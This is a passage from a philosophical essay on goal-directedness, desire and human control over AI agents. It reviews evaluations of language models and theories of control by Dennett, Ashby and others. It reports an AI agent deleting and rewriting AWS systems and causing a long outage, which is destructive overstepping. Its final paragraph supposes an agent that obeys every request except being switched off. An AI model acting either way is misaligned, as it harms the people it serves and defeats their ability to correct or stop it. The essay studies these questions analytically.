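Neither test separates a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Each term is an average score. "Random" is the score for choosing actions at random. "Full use" is the score the model would get if it applied all its ability, so a weak model can be fully goal-directed.

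The models built towers by choosing from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an instrument whose error was typically a tenth of the height. A separate task tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was all it had to do. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.2, and its measuring skill would allow 16.8. Its score is its actual gain over random pairs divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

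In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have been fully goal-directed. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

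Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A low score is also ambiguous. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the tower half-heartedly, or it may have learned in training to prefer short answers. In the second case it has two targets, and the formula counts only one.

A navigation experiment found signs of such a second pull. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square one step at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and had six densities of wall. It chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and more maze-like. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping start and goal,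 made no statistically significant difference.

They then added keys. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of walks, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of walks, compared with 75.5 per cent without the key.

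The instructions gave the model no reason to collect a useless key, so its pull towards the key probably came from training, perhaps from games in which a key is worth having. One could call this pull a weak desire for keys or a habit of moving towards them. Powers's method suggests testing which it is by blocking the path to the key and seeing whether the model goes around.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of a set-point than behaviour alone, though a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that the recorded goal steers the model, one would have to change that record and see whether the model headed for a different square.

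Regulators may want a scale rather than a yes-or-no answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, describes a Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Its levels run from purely reactive behaviour to self-directed agency across contexts, and they are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk. The test examines, among other things, whether a system keeps to its goal when somebody tries to redirect it. The second robot would do badly on this measure because it obeys whoever is typing, but that obedience is what gives its user control. A high score benefits a user only if the system can tell her from an intruder.

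### Free will as explanation

The question in these tests is how well a goal accounts for behaviour. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List bases an account of free will on a similar question. He sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control over its actions, so that those states make the difference to what it does.

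List takes from Dennett the aim of describing a free will "worth wanting", the view that it evolved, and the use of the intentional stance to find it. But for Dennett, a system that we can usefully and richly predict from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, whereas List treats success in explaining as evidence that a system is one.

Dennett and List also differ over alternative possibilities. Dennett discussed Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", and concluded that a choice can be free even if the person could not have done otherwise. List thinks that Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to abandon his values. He defends alternatives in deterministic systems by distinguishing levels of description. The exact state of a computer may determine what it does next. But a coarser description, such as "comparing two airlines",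 fits many exact states, some of which lead it to choose one airline and some the other, so both choices are possible at that level.

List defines a desire thinly, as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. This definition does not exclude thermostats, but he denies free will to them and to chess computers because we can explain both just as well without mentioning choice. He suggests that an AI system may have free will if it is so complex that other explanations are not practical. Having to wait for a prompt does not disqualify it, since a hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant.

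One difficulty is that what counts as practical depends on who is explaining. If engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of the travel agent, it would seem odd to say that the agent had thereby lost its free will. List could answer that the engineers had only lost their evidence for it. But then free will must consist in something besides the usefulness of the explanation, and the three conditions must specify what that is without relying on the explanatory test.

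### Whether language models want anything

The main objection to ascribing desires to language models is that their outputs don't reflect stable inner states. A model may give different users inconsistent answers, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. *Can AI systems have free will?* links this to the criticism that such a model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that fits its input statistically. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models in conversation did not aim at any goal of their own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in the same year that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. If so, when a chatbot says it wants something, the desire belongs to the character and not to the model playing it.

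Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that inner states that work as beliefs could be very useful for predicting text, so training may produce them even though it rewards only prediction. List uses this argument to support ascribing beliefs, but it applies less easily to desires. To predict a chess player's next move, a model may need to represent what the player wants, which is different from wanting it. Evidence that an agent works towards something over many steps bears more directly on whether it has desires. Chin and colleagues would count an AI system as a goal-setter on such evidence. They say companies "want" profit in the same functional sense, without being conscious.

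The objection from inconsistency counts less against control than against lasting desires. The second robot's goal changes whenever somebody types a number, but each goal steers the robot while it lasts. Similarly, if a language model takes on a new aim with each prompt, that is evidence against its having lasting desires of its own, but not against its steering towards a target during a task. The objection about characters has the same weakness. An actor who plays a burglar doesn't want the jewels, but if he really opens the safe, the character's wish has guided his actions.

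### People as the controllers

When the controllers are people, they clearly have desires, and the harder question is whether they can bring about what they want. Chin and colleagues approach this question through people's own goals rather than through control over AI. They give the analogy of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so stays hungry. Similarly, people might direct every AI system they own and still not get what they need. They might also get it reliably without directing the systems at all.

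Chin and colleagues say that being in control requires four things: setting and resetting goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough variety to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit together. The woman who wants to fly to Lisbon must be able to change her mind. Her agent needs access to actual fares and a way round a cancelled flight, and it must not pursue subgoals that defeat her purpose, such as saving money by booking a flight that leaves before she can reach the airport.

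One of Chin and colleagues' cases shows how loosely the word "goal" can be used. They report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of the systems of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. They describe this as an AI system resetting some of AWS's goals. But the agent may instead have chosen a bad subgoal to complete a task that somebody at AWS had set. The company loses control either way, but the remedies differ. An agent with a bad subgoal needs a better planner or narrower permissions, but one with its own goal might use a better planner against the company.

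Their definition largely takes the goal-setter's desires as given. They discuss recommendation systems that draw people towards extremism, and say that someone loses control when her lower-level goals stop serving her higher-level ones, such as a peaceful society. If the system also changed her higher-level goals to match, she would set goals that fit together and achieve them, so by this definition she would be in control. Anyone who disagrees needs a further condition about where her goals came from, such as that no manipulator had the power to choose them.

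In *Control* (2022), tsvibt asks what determines the directions in which a mind pushes the world. The essay uses the term "control" rather than "values" because talk of values assumes too much. A mind's values may change as it learns, may conflict, or may not be clearly separate from the rest of the mind, and the direction in which it pushes the world may not be represented anywhere inside it. The essay offers several definitions of control, none of which tsvibt considers satisfactory.

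In one of its examples, a desire for ice cream controls where a person walks. Dennett requires a controller to have desires, and a desire for ice cream presumably has none of its own. If this is a proper use of "control", the desires he wanted controllers to have can be controllers themselves without meeting his condition. He could reply that the person controls her walking and her desire is only part of how she does it.

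The essay also considers two agents with the same decision-making machinery but entirely different goals. That machinery controls what both agents think and do, though it doesn't favour either goal. In the comments, a reader objected that control is simply what control systems do, and that a mind's purposes are its set-points. In reply, tsvibt said that this leaves open where the set-points come from and how one would find them in a mind.

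The account of delegation is the most relevant part for people who use AI. tsvibt uses *cybernetic control* for cases where one thing sets the criterion that another applies and is also mostly superior to it in the reach and power of its control. Someone who sets a thermostat has this control over it, but someone who asks a free person for a favour does not, because that person can refuse and the asker isn't superior to them. Ashby doesn't require superiority, so his controller may be far less capable than the regulator, as long as the regulator obeys.

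The two accounts therefore disagree about someone whose AI agent is more capable than she is and has so far done everything she asked. By Ashby's definition she controls the outcome, but by the essay's she lacks cybernetic control. Dennett's definition requires that she be able to put the agent into "whichever" state she wants, and she might want it switched off. If it would carry out every request except that one, she has been getting what she wants without controlling the agent.
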